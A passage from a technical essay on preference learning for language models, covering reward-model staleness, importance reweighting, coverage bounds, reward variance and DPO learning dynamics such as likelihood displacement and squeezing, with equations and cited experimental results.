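and the two sides are typically equal only before the first update. Statisticians call an estimate inconsistent if it misses its target even with unlimited data. The reward model is inconsistent in this sense once the policy has moved, and so in general is the direction in which it pushes the policy.

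The inequality doesn't give the size of the gap. A straight line is a very poor reward model, whereas a network with billions of parameters may fit old and new responses almost equally well. The argument shows that more data won't necessarily solve the problem, but experiments are needed to measure how serious the problem is.

### Giving old comparisons new weights

Ackermann and colleagues propose to refit the reward model on the old comparisons, counting each one according to how much likelier the learner is to write its two responses now than when the data were collected. The importance weight of a comparison is

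$$w(x,y_c,y_r) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_c \mid x)\,\pi_0(y_r \mid x)}$$

If the learner is now three times as likely to write each of the two responses in an old comparison, that comparison counts nine times. The probabilities of the prompt and the label are the same under the old and current policies, so they cancel. The weighted average loss over old comparisons then equals, in expectation, the plain average over comparisons the learner would generate today, so nobody has to write or label new responses.

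Zhou and colleagues' WPO method weights comparisons by the learner's current probabilities alone. Ackermann and colleagues show that this correction is exact only if the policy that generated the responses gave them all equal probability. Otherwise, responses that were common in the old data get too much weight.

Exact weights have a practical drawback. Let $\tilde\phi$ be the parameters fitted with weights to $N$ comparisons, $W$ the largest possible weight and $C$ the largest possible loss on one comparison. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

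$$\mathcal{L}_{\pi_\theta}(\tilde\phi) - \mathcal{L}_{\pi_\theta}(\phi_{\text{new}}) \;\le\; 4W\,\mathfrak{R}_N + W C\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}$$

where $\mathfrak{R}_N$ measures how easily the reward model can fit random noise in $N$ comparisons. For ordinary networks this shrinks towards zero as $N$ grows, so the weighted fit is consistent. But the last term is proportional to $W/\sqrt{N}$, and doubling the largest weight means that four times as many comparisons are needed for the same guarantee. Weights on text can be huge. If the learner has become 10% likelier to choose each token of two 50-token responses, their comparison has a weight of $1.1^{100}$, or about 14,000. A few comparisons could then dominate the fit.

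For language models, Ackermann and colleagues therefore flattened the weights by raising them to the power 0.001. They also compared the learner with a blend of itself and $\pi_0$ rather than $\pi_0$ alone, which limits the ratio to 10 before flattening. Recomputing the weights after every update would take too much computation, so they refitted the reward model once every 100,000 training samples. At each refit they also reset the reference policy in the KL penalty to the current learner, since the new reward model should be most accurate on that learner's outputs.

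The main experiments used summaries of Reddit posts and short chatbot answers. A strong existing reward model with 8 billion parameters replaced the human judge. It labelled about 278,000 pairs of responses from the starting model and later judged the trained model's responses, so the labels were perfectly accurate by the standard of the test. The table shows how often the reward model rated the trained model's response higher than the one in the dataset.

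| Task and learner | Ordinary RLHF | One refit | Two refits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chatbot, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The gains on summaries are large. The first row averages three runs, with standard deviations below 3 points, while the other rows come from single runs. The 28-point jump for Pythia 2.8B is partly due to a weak baseline, since DPO reached 64.8% on the same comparisons. With GPT-4.1 nano as the judge instead of the reward model, two refits raised the win rate from 57.0% to 70.4%. The extra fitting added only 104 minutes to a training run that otherwise took 549.

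It is less clear that the weights produced these gains. In another single run with Pythia 1B, ordinary PPO scored 59.6% and the full method 71.7%. Moving the KL reference without refitting the reward model reached 67.5%, about two thirds of the improvement. The flattening also left the weights nearly equal. With the settings used, no weight could exceed about 1.002, and a comparison lost half its weight only if the learner had become about $10^{301}$ times less likely to write the pair. For two 50-token responses, every token would have to become about a thousand times less likely. Less extreme flattening, with powers up to 0.03, gave win rates between 70.0% and 74.3% with no clear trend. No control refitted the reward model with equal weights to separate the effect of the weights from that of refitting.

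A small demonstration with unflattened weights is cleaner evidence for the principle. The policy chose points on a plane, the true reward was a bumpy surface, and the reward model was a network with only four hidden units, far too few to represent the whole surface. As the policy moved, the reward model became less accurate on the policy's choices, and ordinary training stalled. Refitting the reward model with the weights brought the policy close to the optimum in three rounds.

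### What reweighting can and can't recover

If reweighting works, the old labels must contain information about the learner's new behaviour that the reward model had not used. A misspecified reward model cannot fit every comparison well, and an unweighted fit favours accuracy on the starting policy's behaviour. Reweighting changes which comparisons the model fits best. Its success would count against the strong claim that comparisons from an earlier policy are nearly worthless. It would support the weak claim, because the same labels become more useful when the fit gives more weight to the relevant ones.

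The method can only emphasise comparisons already in the dataset. Suppose that, in the length example, 1% of the starting model's answers had been over 400 words. Only one pair in 10,000 would compare two long answers, so a set of 278,000 pairs would contain about 28. Giving those pairs large weights could turn the slope negative, but any unusual labels among them would have a big effect. If the set contained no such pairs, no weighting could show that long answers get worse with length.

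Reweighting also requires the probability of each response under the policy that wrote it. Developers have these probabilities for their own earlier models, but usually not for responses written by people or closed models. Refitting the reward model every 25,000 or 50,000 samples gave worse results than refitting it every 100,000, probably because PPO also trains a network to predict future reward, and this network is inaccurate for a while after each change of reward model.

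### Using new responses without new labels

The learner writes new responses during training anyway, so only the judgements of them are expensive. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) combines unlabelled new responses with labelled old ones. Its method, DIAL, attaches two outputs to one language model: a reward, fitted to the old labels in the usual way, and a critic, trained to distinguish old responses from new ones by the model's internal representations of them. DIAL also trains the model to make those representations harder for the critic to tell apart. If old and new responses have similar representations, a rule that separates good old responses from bad ones may also work on the new ones.

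DIAL measures the difference between the distributions of old and new responses with the Wasserstein distance, which is the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. Unlike importance weights, this distance is still useful when the two sets of responses don't overlap.

Wu and Choudhury tested DIAL during RLHF by training a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on 227 prompts from XSTest, a set of questions that sound dangerous but may be harmless, such as how to kill a Python process. The true reward was whether the model correctly complied or refused, as judged by a larger model. After each of 20 passes of PPO, the Gemma model wrote one response per prompt, and DIAL adapted the reward model to these responses. In three runs, the Gemma model improved faster than with a fixed reward model and did better on held-out prompts. This evidence is encouraging but slight, because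 the test was small and the DIAL runs also halved their learning rates every five passes. Wu and Choudhury did find, however, that the same schedule did not help the baseline.

Other experiments with DIAL show when unlabelled responses can replace new labels. A reward model fitted to English legal advice ranked Korean translations with 60% accuracy. DIAL raised this to 68%, close to the 69% achieved with labelled Korean data. DIAL worked much less well when a reward model fitted to short fragments of student arguments had to score whole essays. It raised the correlation with human marks from 0.52 to 0.58, compared with 0.86 for a reward model trained on labelled essays. Translation preserves most of what makes an answer good, but a whole essay has qualities that no fragment shows. A learner that changes mainly in style may resemble the translation case, and one that acquires new abilities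 may resemble the essay case.

Wu and Choudhury also prove that the error on new responses is at most the error on old ones plus a multiple of the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions. This is a distance between the texts, which the old data and the current policy fix. DIAL instead reduces the distance between internal representations of the texts, which can shrink without any gain in accuracy. Wu and Choudhury give an example in which the task is to find the odd one out. If the labelled lists contain fruit and one vegetable, and the unlabelled lists contain vegetables and one fruit, the network can match fruit with vegetables and learn to reject whatever resembles fruit. In RLHF, the equivalent mistake would be to match good old responses with bad new ones.

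### How distance multiplies the reward model's error

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, combine the accuracy of a reward model and the relevance of its data in one expression. Let $J^{*}(\theta)$ be the value of the KL-regularised objective for the learner under the true reward, and $J^{\phi}(\theta)$ its value under the learned reward. Both rewards lie between 0 and 1. Then

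$$\big|J^{\phi}(\theta) - J^{*}(\theta)\big| \;\le\; \mathcal{C}(\theta)\,\sqrt{L_{\text{train}}(\phi)}, \qquad \mathcal{C}(\theta) = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{train}}}\!\left[\left(\frac{D_\theta(x,y)}{D_{\text{train}}(x,y)}\right)^{2}\right]}$$

where $D_{\text{train}}$ is the distribution of prompts and responses behind the old comparisons, $D_\theta$ is the learner's distribution, and $L_{\text{train}}$ is the reward model's mean squared error on $D_{\text{train}}$. The KL penalty is the same in both objectives, so it cancels, and only the reward model's average error on the learner's responses remains. Tang and colleagues rewrite that average as one over the old data, weighted by the ratio $D_\theta/D_{\text{train}}$, and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality separates the ratio from the error.

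The coefficient $\mathcal{C}(\theta)$ measures coverage and equals 1 if the learner has not changed. If the learner now writes only the kinds of responses that made up 1% of the old data, the ratio is 100 for that 1% and zero for the rest, so $\mathcal{C}(\theta)$ is 10. A typical error of 0.05 on the old data could then become an error of 0.5 on the new responses, which is half the scale.

Halving this bound requires either cutting the mean squared error to a quarter or raising the share of relevant responses from 1% to 4%. If the squared error is inversely proportional to the number of comparisons, the first option requires four times as many comparisons. The two options are then roughly equivalent, because each quadruples the number of relevant responses. But a misspecified reward model's error can't fall below a certain level, and once it reaches that level, only raising the share of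 relevant responses can lower the bound. Tang and colleagues discuss both uses of a labelling budget but derive no rule for dividing it between them.

They also show that $\mathcal{C}(\theta)$ is at most the product of two factors, one for the change in prompts and one for the change in responses. So comparisons can lose relevance because users ask new questions, even if the learner would answer the old ones exactly as before.

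The bound describes the worst case, but the reward model's largest errors may be on responses the learner avoids. The bound is also uninformative when its right-hand side exceeds 1. Developers cannot calculate $L_{\text{train}}$ from preference labels, because comparisons provide information only about differences between rewards.

### Why an accurate reward model may teach slowly

Developers often choose a reward model by its accuracy, the share of test pairs it ranks in the same order as the judge, but this can mislead them. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the best reward models, higher scores on the accuracy test RewardBench correlated with worse language models after RLHF. One reason is that the test pairs may not resemble what the learner writes. But even a reward model that ranks every pair correctly can work poorly for training.

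Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, explain this by the variance of the scores over the learner's own responses:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\big(r_\phi(x,y)-r_\phi(x,y')\big)^2\Big]$$

Reinforcement learning makes a response more likely to the extent that its score beats the learner's average. If all the learner's responses get nearly the same score, there is little to reinforce, even if the scores rank them correctly. In the school example, the pupil would learn little if the assistant ranked all the pupil's drafts correctly but gave every one between 40.1 and 40.3 marks out of 100, and gave widely differing marks only to historians' work.

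Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the true reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to $\mathrm{Var}^{-1/3}$, where $\mathrm{Var}$ is the variance of the reward model's scores on the starting policy's responses, averaged over the training prompts. If the variance is a thousand times lower, this minimum time is ten times longer. Training with a perfectly accurate reward model can therefore be arbitrarily slow. An almost completely inaccurate reward model can still allow fast training, provided that it gives a high score to one good response the learner sometimes writes. In a simplified setting, they also construct two reward models and two groups of policies such that each reward model works quickly for one group and very slowly for the other.

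Their main experiment tests the effect of relevant comparisons directly. They trained five reward models for the same learner, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. For a share of the prompts, the comparisons were between the learner's own responses, and for the rest they came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of other models' responses. A strong reward model supplied all the labels and served as the true reward. The prompts and the source of the labels stayed the same, although the quality of the responses may have differed.

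| Prompts with the learner's own responses | Variance of scores | Accuracy on the learner's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |

Relevant comparisons doubled the variance and raised accuracy on the learner's responses by about 7 points, a substantial gain given that guessing gives 50%. Using them for half the prompts gave about three quarters of each improvement and barely reduced accuracy on UltraFeedback. A test on other models' responses would have ranked the five reward models in almost the reverse order of their accuracy on the learner's responses.

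Razin and colleagues then trained the learner with each reward model, and with a perfectly accurate one whose scores they had moved closer together. After one pass through the data, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These correlations come from a handful of reward models, and the correlation for accuracy is negative partly because the modified model was designed to be accurate but to make the learner improve slowly.

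For the first couple of passes, one of the learned reward models produced faster progress than the true reward, whose scores on this learner's responses had a variance of only 0.256. With longer training, the gains from learned rewards levelled off sooner than those from the true reward and sometimes reversed. The variance of a reward model's scores affects how fast the learner changes, but whether those changes are improvements depends on the model's accuracy. For example, a publicly available reward model based on Gemma 2B gave the most varied scores for every learner tested and produced the largest rise in its own scores, but it was too inaccurate for the learners trained on it to give the best responses.

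Multiplying all the scores by ten would raise their variance a hundredfold, but it would also amplify the noise in the updates. Razin and colleagues put all their reward models on a common scale, and rescaling did not change the results in early tests. The reward model has to learn which differences among the learner's responses matter, and comparisons between such responses are a natural way to teach it.

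### Matching the reward model to the learner's family

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found a further mismatch, which involves the network the reward model is built from. Their benchmark asks a reward model to pick the one correct response out of four on most of its 1,865 prompts. They compared benchmark scores with performance in two uses. The first was best-of-N sampling, in which a fixed language model writes several responses, here 16, and the reward model picks one. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores correlated strongly (0.87) with the quality of the chosen responses. This fits the theory, since only the ranking of responses matters when the language model isn't being trained, and Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N sampling.

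With PPO, by contrast, extra accuracy on the benchmark made little difference above a modest level. Malik and colleagues trained one learner, Tulu 3 8B, with each of 17 reward models. The learner started with an average of 54.1 across nine tests, and a version trained by DPO on the same preference data scored 60.3. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced learners about as good as the DPO version, and the best learner was slightly better.

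However, results dropped sharply when the reward model started from a different line of models than the learner, even if it scored near the top of the benchmark. They also dropped when its training prompts came from a different collection than the PPO prompts. The difference in starting model had the larger effect, and a second setting of the KL penalty did not remove it. The mismatched reward models were still closely related to the learner, since they were built on Llama 3.1 Instruct, which descends from the same base model as Tulu 3.

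The effect of the prompts is what we would expect from the prompt factor in Tang and colleagues' bound. The effect of lineage is harder to interpret, because two reward models can be trained on the same comparisons but start from different networks. A reward model that starts from a network in the learner's own family may separate the learner's typical responses more clearly, which would increase the variance of its scores. If so, the comparisons themselves may still be useful to a learner from another family. Malik and colleagues accordingly advise developers to apply a successful reward model's training recipe to their own model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

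## What a direct update does with responses the learner rarely produces

DPO has no separate reward model that can go out of date. It updates the learner directly on the compared responses, so relevance can matter only through the size and direction of those updates. Zhang and colleagues argued for the strong claim on the grounds that the update shrinks to nothing if the reference policy would never give the chosen response. The gradient of the DPO loss shows whether this happens.

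### The size of the first update

For a single comparison, let the margin be

$$m = \beta \log \frac{\rho_\theta(x,y_c)}{\rho_\theta(x,y_r)}$$

so that the loss is $-\log\sigma(m)$. Its derivative with respect to $m$ is $-\sigma(-m)$. The reference policy stays fixed during training, so only the learner's probabilities contribute to the derivative of $m$. Let $g_c$ and $g_r$ be the gradients of the learner's log-probabilities for the chosen and the rejected response. The chain rule then gives the gradient of the loss, which Rafailov and colleagues derived:

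$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,(g_c - g_r)$$

Training moves the parameters against this gradient, which pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down. The weight $\sigma(-m)$ sets the strength of both pushes. It is close to one when the learner has moved the wrong way on a pair, and close to zero when the learner already separates the two responses much better than the reference policy does. Rafailov and colleagues found that leaving out this weight could make a language model degenerate.

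At the first step, the learner and the reference policy are identical, so the margin is zero and every pair has a weight of one half, no matter how unlikely its responses are.

Zhang and colleagues' argument would also require the weight to vanish soon afterwards. But with $\beta = 0.1$, the weight falls to 1% only when the learner's odds of giving the chosen response over the rejected one have risen by a factor of about $10^{20}$. By then the learner has learned the comparison, and the method is designed to give it a small weight. The argument could apply if a developer first trained the learner to imitate the chosen responses but kept an older model as the reference policy, but it doesn't show that rare responses get no gradient in ordinary DPO.

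However, equal weights don't produce equal changes in probability. A language model turns scores called logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. If a learner has a separate, freely adjustable logit for each possible response, raising the log-probability of the chosen response slightly lowers every other logit, and lowering that of the rejected response raises them by the same amounts. These side effects cancel, so a DPO step raises the chosen logit, lowers the rejected one equally, and leaves the rest unchanged, whatever the probabilities are. But adding one to a logit multiplies a response's probability by at most about 2.7, so a response with a tiny probability remains very unlikely after such a change.

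### Four possible answers

Suppose a learner can give four answers to a prompt. It gives A with probability 0.50, B with 0.48, and C and D with 0.01 each. Their true rewards are 0, 1, 3 and 2, so the learner's expected reward is 0.53. One developer trains it on a common pair, B over A, and another trains it on a rare pair of better answers, C over D. Both labels are correct, and the reward gap is 1 in each pair. Each training step raises the better answer's logit by 1 and lowers the worse answer's by 1.

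| Steps | Expected reward, trained on B over A | Expected reward, trained on C over D |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.39 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 2.51 |

The first step on the common pair gains about eleven times as much as the first step on the rare pair. With very small steps, the ratio would be nearly fifty. But the common pair mostly moves probability from A to B, and once B has almost all of it, further steps on that pair gain almost nothing. Steps on the rare pair keep multiplying the probability of C, which reaches 17% after three steps and 80% after six, so a pair that was irrelevant to the learner's behaviour at the start became relevant through training.

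In this example, the relevance of the pairs determines how fast the learner improves early on, and the quality of the chosen answer determines how well it eventually performs. A learner that generated its own pairs would compare C with D, the useful pair, only about once in 5,000 pairs, although C would appear in about one pair in 50.

The example leaves out three features of real training. First, DPO steps shrink as the margin grows. With $\beta = 0.1$, the weight after six steps would be 0.23 instead of 0.5, so the rare pair would take somewhat longer to overtake the common one.

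The strength of the pull toward the reference policy, $\beta$, matters more. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a judge prefers C to D only 73% of the time, and the other 27% of labels push the logits back. The opposing updates balance when the margin equals the reward gap, which is 1 here. Each logit has then moved by $1/(2\beta)$. With $\beta = 0.1$ this is five units, enough for training on the rare pair to reach an expected reward of 2.00. With $\beta = 1$ it is half a unit, and training on the rare pair reaches only 0.54, compared with 0.75 for the common pair. The common pair gives the better final result whenever $\beta$ is above about 0.16. So if training holds the learner close to its starting point, less relevant data can lower the final reward as well as slow early learning.

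The remaining simplification is treating each response as if it had its own logit. In practice, one set of parameters produces all responses, so a change made for one also affects others.

### How both responses can lose probability

The DPO loss depends only on the ratio between the two responses' probabilities, so it can improve while both responses become less likely, provided the rejected one's probability falls by a larger factor. The lost probability then goes to other responses. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call a fall in the chosen response's probability "likelihood displacement". It is benign if the probability goes to responses as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

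Suppose a model's last layer places three one-word answers on a line according to how strongly they deny something, with "Yes" at −1, "No" at 1 and "Never" at 2. The model starts with probabilities of 5%, 85% and 10%, and training can only slide it along the line. To raise the odds of "No" against "Never", training has to slide the model towards "Yes". After two units, "Never" has fallen to 0.4%, but "No" has also fallen, to 24%, and "Yes" has risen to 76%. The odds of "No" against "Never" have risen from 8.5 to 63, which lowers the loss.

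Razin and colleagues observed the same effect in real networks, which have thousands of such directions. They trained language models to give one-word answers when asked whether they agreed with a statement, using a single prompt in each run. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, while "Maybe", "No" and "Never" gained. These are the largest falls during training, averaged over ten prompts. The preferred words were already very likely before training, so high relevance did not prevent the falls.

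Razin and colleagues explain the effect through the vectors the network uses to represent words. Let $W_z$ be the vector with which the last layer scores a word $z$. When the responses are single words and $z$ is neither of them, its log-probability changes at a rate that depends on

$$\langle W_z,\; W_{y_c} - W_{y_r} \rangle$$

where the angle brackets denote the inner product, which is large when two vectors point the same way. If the chosen and rejected words have similar vectors, most of what they share cancels. What remains may point towards a word with quite a different meaning.

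For longer responses, the similarity of the network's internal states also matters. Let $H_c$ and $H_r$ be the sums of the internal vectors from which the network predicts each token of the chosen and rejected responses. The centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H_c, H_r\rangle - \lVert H_c\rVert^2$$

A higher score means that the current model represents the two responses more similarly. Razin and colleagues grouped UltraFeedback comparisons by score into sets of 512 and trained models on these sets. The chosen responses lost more probability as the score rose, and they gained probability in the lowest-scoring sets. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict these changes.

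In one of their experiments, training on on-policy data made two chat models refuse fewer unsafe requests, although the aim was to make them refuse more. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt, and a judge model marked refusals as better. Because the models already refused most requests, over 70% of the pairs contained two refusals, and another model decided which was better. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. The rates on held-out prompts fell similarly.

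Training on pairs that other models had written and people had labelled caused neither likelihood displacement nor a fall in refusals, so these less relevant comparisons worked better than the learner's own responses. But Razin and colleagues also kept only the 5% of on-policy pairs with the lowest CHES scores, adjusted for length, and training on those increased refusals and worked better than training on all the on-policy pairs. The pairs they kept were still the learner's own, so the problem came from comparing near-identical responses, which on-policy sampling tends to produce when a model's behaviour is already consistent.

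Likelihood displacement can also be useful. If the replies on the line were insulting, curt and courteous instead of "Never", "No" and "Yes", training on a comparison that prefers the curt reply to the insulting one would make the courteous reply more likely, even though no judge had seen it.

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with 100 artificial responses whose rewards depended on 16 shared features. The comparisons covered only 50 of the responses and left out the best one. Both DPO and reinforcement learning lowered the average log-probability of the chosen responses and raised that of the best response. In another test, Song and colleagues removed the shared features, so that a comparison gave no information about any other response. DPO still moved probability to responses outside the data, but without regard to their quality. A learner's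 ability to improve beyond the compared responses thus depends on whether its internal features track what makes a response good.

### When the rejected response is already unlikely

On-policy pairs can fail because the two responses are too similar. Pairs from other sources have a different weakness, which comes from lowering the probability of text that the learner would hardly ever write.

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, study how an update on one input, $x_u$, changes a model's predictions on another, $x_o$. For a small step of size $\eta$, the change in log-probabilities is approximately

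$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x_o) \approx -\eta\,\mathcal{A}(x_o)\,\mathcal{K}(x_o,x_u)\,\mathcal{G}(x_u)$$

The term $\mathcal{G}$ is the push that the loss applies to the logits on the training example. $\mathcal{K}$ measures how strongly the network links the two inputs, and $\mathcal{A}$ converts changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities, given the model's current predictions. For example, training a network to recognise a handwritten 4 also makes it more likely to classify a similar-looking 9 as a 4. In the same way, training on a chosen response slightly raises the probability of similar responses.

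DPO adds a push against the rejected response to the push toward the chosen one. With single-token responses, the side effects of the two pushes cancel. Longer chosen and rejected responses soon diverge, after which the network predicts their next tokens from different contexts, so the two pushes act on separate distributions. The downward push lowers the rejected token's logit and raises every other token's logit in proportion to that token's current probability, so the most likely of those tokens gets the largest increase.

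The table shows a single downward push of size one on a distribution over four tokens. In one case the push is against the rarest token, and in the other against the most common one.

| Token | Before | After a push against token 4 | After a push against token 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 95.7% | 88.4% |
| 2 | 8% | 3.7% | 9.4% |
| 3 | 1% | 0.4% | 1.1% |
| 4 | 1% | 0.2% | 1.1% |

Pushing down the rare token more than halves the probability of token 2, which was not part of the comparison, and concentrates probability further on what the model already preferred. Pushing down the common token instead spreads probability among the alternatives. Ren and Sutherland call the concentration the squeezing effect. They prove that it occurs in logistic regression and gets worse as the rejected output becomes less likely.

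This helps explain why, when Ren and Sutherland tracked various responses similar to the chosen or rejected ones during off-policy DPO, they found that none became more likely. According to their analysis, the probability went to whatever the model already favoured most, which could make it repeat the same phrases. A learner usually gives high probability to responses it samples from itself, so pushing them down does less harm. In a language model, upward and downward pushes interact across many tokens. The proof covers a simpler case, so it supports this explanation but does not establish how much of the damage squeezing causes.

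If the explanation is right, the update on an unlikely rejected response is too strong, not too weak as Zhang and colleagues suggest. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that take both images and text, supports this view. It attributes squeezing to rejected responses to which the model already assigns low probability. The DPO weight should be small enough to stop the update from lowering their probability further, but it is often too large.

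Developers can reduce the problem without collecting new comparisons. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), which develops the same analysis, first trains the model to imitate both responses in each pair, including the rejected one. This makes the rejected response more likely before DPO pushes it down, and other responses then lose probability more slowly. A developer can therefore make comparisons more relevant by moving the learner towards the data. Rafailov and colleagues' recipe for public datasets first trained the model to imitate only the chosen responses.

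Another remedy changes the optimisation method. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats squeezing and likelihood displacement as the same effect. It finds that updates against rejected responses grow fastest in the directions where the loss has the highest curvature, and uses an algorithm that limits movement in those directions.

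Removing the downward push altogether might make the model generalise less well, though. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates the effects of the two pushes during DPO. It found that the downward push had no clear effect on the model's progress on data like its training set, but did shape its behaviour on unfamiliar data later in training. This may partly explain why DPO generalises better than imitation.

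### What the comparisons have to cover

These mechanisms show what can go wrong with particular pairs. Coverage theory asks what a whole dataset needs in order to guarantee a good policy. In the bound on reward error by Tang, Chen and He, the coverage coefficient was a kind of average of the ratio between the learner's distribution and that of the old data. Song and colleagues use the largest ratio instead. Assume that the reference policy wrote the compared responses. The data have global coverage if, for every possible policy $\pi$,

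$$\max_{x,y}\; \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \;\le\; C_{\mathrm{glo}}$$

for some finite number $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$. In the four-answer example, $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ is 100, because some policy always answers C, which the starting policy does with a probability of 0.01. For text, the number is enormous, because even typical long responses have tiny probabilities.

Local coverage requires the same inequality only for policies whose KL divergence from the reference policy is below a limit $\kappa$. The resulting constant, $C_\kappa$, is never larger than $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ and may be far smaller, since it excludes policies that training would never reach.

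Let $J$ be the KL-regularised objective under the true reward, and let $\varepsilon$ be the mean squared error of the learned reward on the reference policy's responses. For DPO, the learned reward is the one implied by the policy's own probabilities. Song and colleagues prove that

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}) \le O\big(C_{\mathrm{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big), \qquad J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\mathrm{RLHF}}) \le O\big(C_{\kappa}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big)$$

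where $\pi^*$ is the best policy and $O(\cdot)$ hides constant factors. Global coverage is also necessary for DPO to have any guarantee. Without it, a DPO policy can fit the data well and still have an objective value of minus infinity.

Suppose a reference policy gives two responses equally often and never gives a third, and the preference dataset contains only the first two. The best policy gives the first two with probabilities of 60% and 40%. Another policy gives them with probabilities of 57% and 38%, and gives the third 5% of the time. The ratio between the first two is 1.5 in both cases, so the DPO loss is identical. But the second policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is infinite, because it sometimes gives the third response and the reference policy never does. The DPO loss doesn't reflect this because DPO applies the KL penalty only through the responses in the dataset.

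RLHF computes the penalty on responses that the learner generates, so if the learner starts to give the third response, the penalty applies immediately. If the reward model's scores lie between $-R'$ and $R'$, which developers can ensure by clipping, the final policy's KL divergence is at most $2R'/\beta$, so local coverage up to that limit is enough.

The infinite loss is an idealisation, because language models never give a response a probability of exactly zero. In practice, a huge $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ makes the guarantee for DPO too weak to be informative. The guarantee for RLHF may also be weak, because $C_\kappa$ can be large. A policy with a modest KL divergence can still give a few responses exponentially more often than the reference policy. Song and colleagues also leave open whether RLHF needs local coverage or whether a weaker condition would be enough.

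Both methods in this theorem learn from the same old comparisons, but RLHF gains its advantage by also using fresh, unlabelled responses. Song and colleagues tested this with HyPO, which adds to DPO a KL penalty computed on the learner's own unlabelled responses. On summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge, HyPO raised the win rate from 42.2% to 46.4% for a 1.4-billion-parameter model and from 44.4% to 50.5% for a 2.8-billion-parameter model. It also reduced the KL divergence from the reference policy by 40% and 29%, respectively. DPO and HyPO used the same labelled data, so better control of behaviour outside the dataset probably explains the gain. HyPO still did worse than PPO, which suggests that coverage does not fully explain RLHF's advantage.

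### How coverage improves during training

If judges also label the learner's new responses, coverage can change. Kim, Yun and colleagues analyse this case in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*. In their version of on-policy DPO, the current learner writes a batch of response pairs, a judge labels them, and a DPO update on this batch produces the next learner. The reference policy stays fixed throughout.

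According to their coverage improvement principle, if the batches are large enough, each update brings the learner closer to the target policy $\pi^*$, and policies closer to the target produce responses that cover it better. This makes the next batch more informative and the next update more accurate.

The proof describes each response by $d$ fixed features. A policy's coverage of the target is the smallest number $C$ such that, in every direction, the features of the target's responses vary at most $C$ times as much as those of the policy's responses. Let $C(r)$ be the largest value of $C$ among policies whose parameters are within distance $r$ of the target's. $C(r)$ can be as large as $e^{2r}$.

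The theory makes four main assumptions:

- The judge's labels follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly.
- Every policy reweights the starting policy by the exponential of a weighted sum of the features, and one such policy is the target.
- The target's responses vary in every direction of the feature space.
- Coverage worsens with distance in a regular way, for which it is enough that $\sqrt{C(r)}$ is a convex function.

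The second assumption is the least realistic, because a neural network's features change as it trains. Under these assumptions, an update on $n$ fresh comparisons takes a learner at distance $r_k$ from the target to a distance of at most $r_{k+1}$, where

$$r_{k+1}^2 \;=\; a\,\frac{C(r_k)}{n}$$

and $a$ collects the remaining factors, including some logarithms.

Suppose $a = 1$, $C(r) = e^{2r}$, and the learner starts at a distance of 3. With batches of 100 comparisons, the bound on the distance falls to 2.0, 0.75, 0.21, 0.12 and 0.11 over five rounds. If all 500 comparisons had come from the starting policy, the same formula would give 0.90, and reaching 0.11 would take about 31,500 comparisons. Batches of 40 would be too small, because the bound after the first round would be larger than 3 and would not shrink in later rounds.

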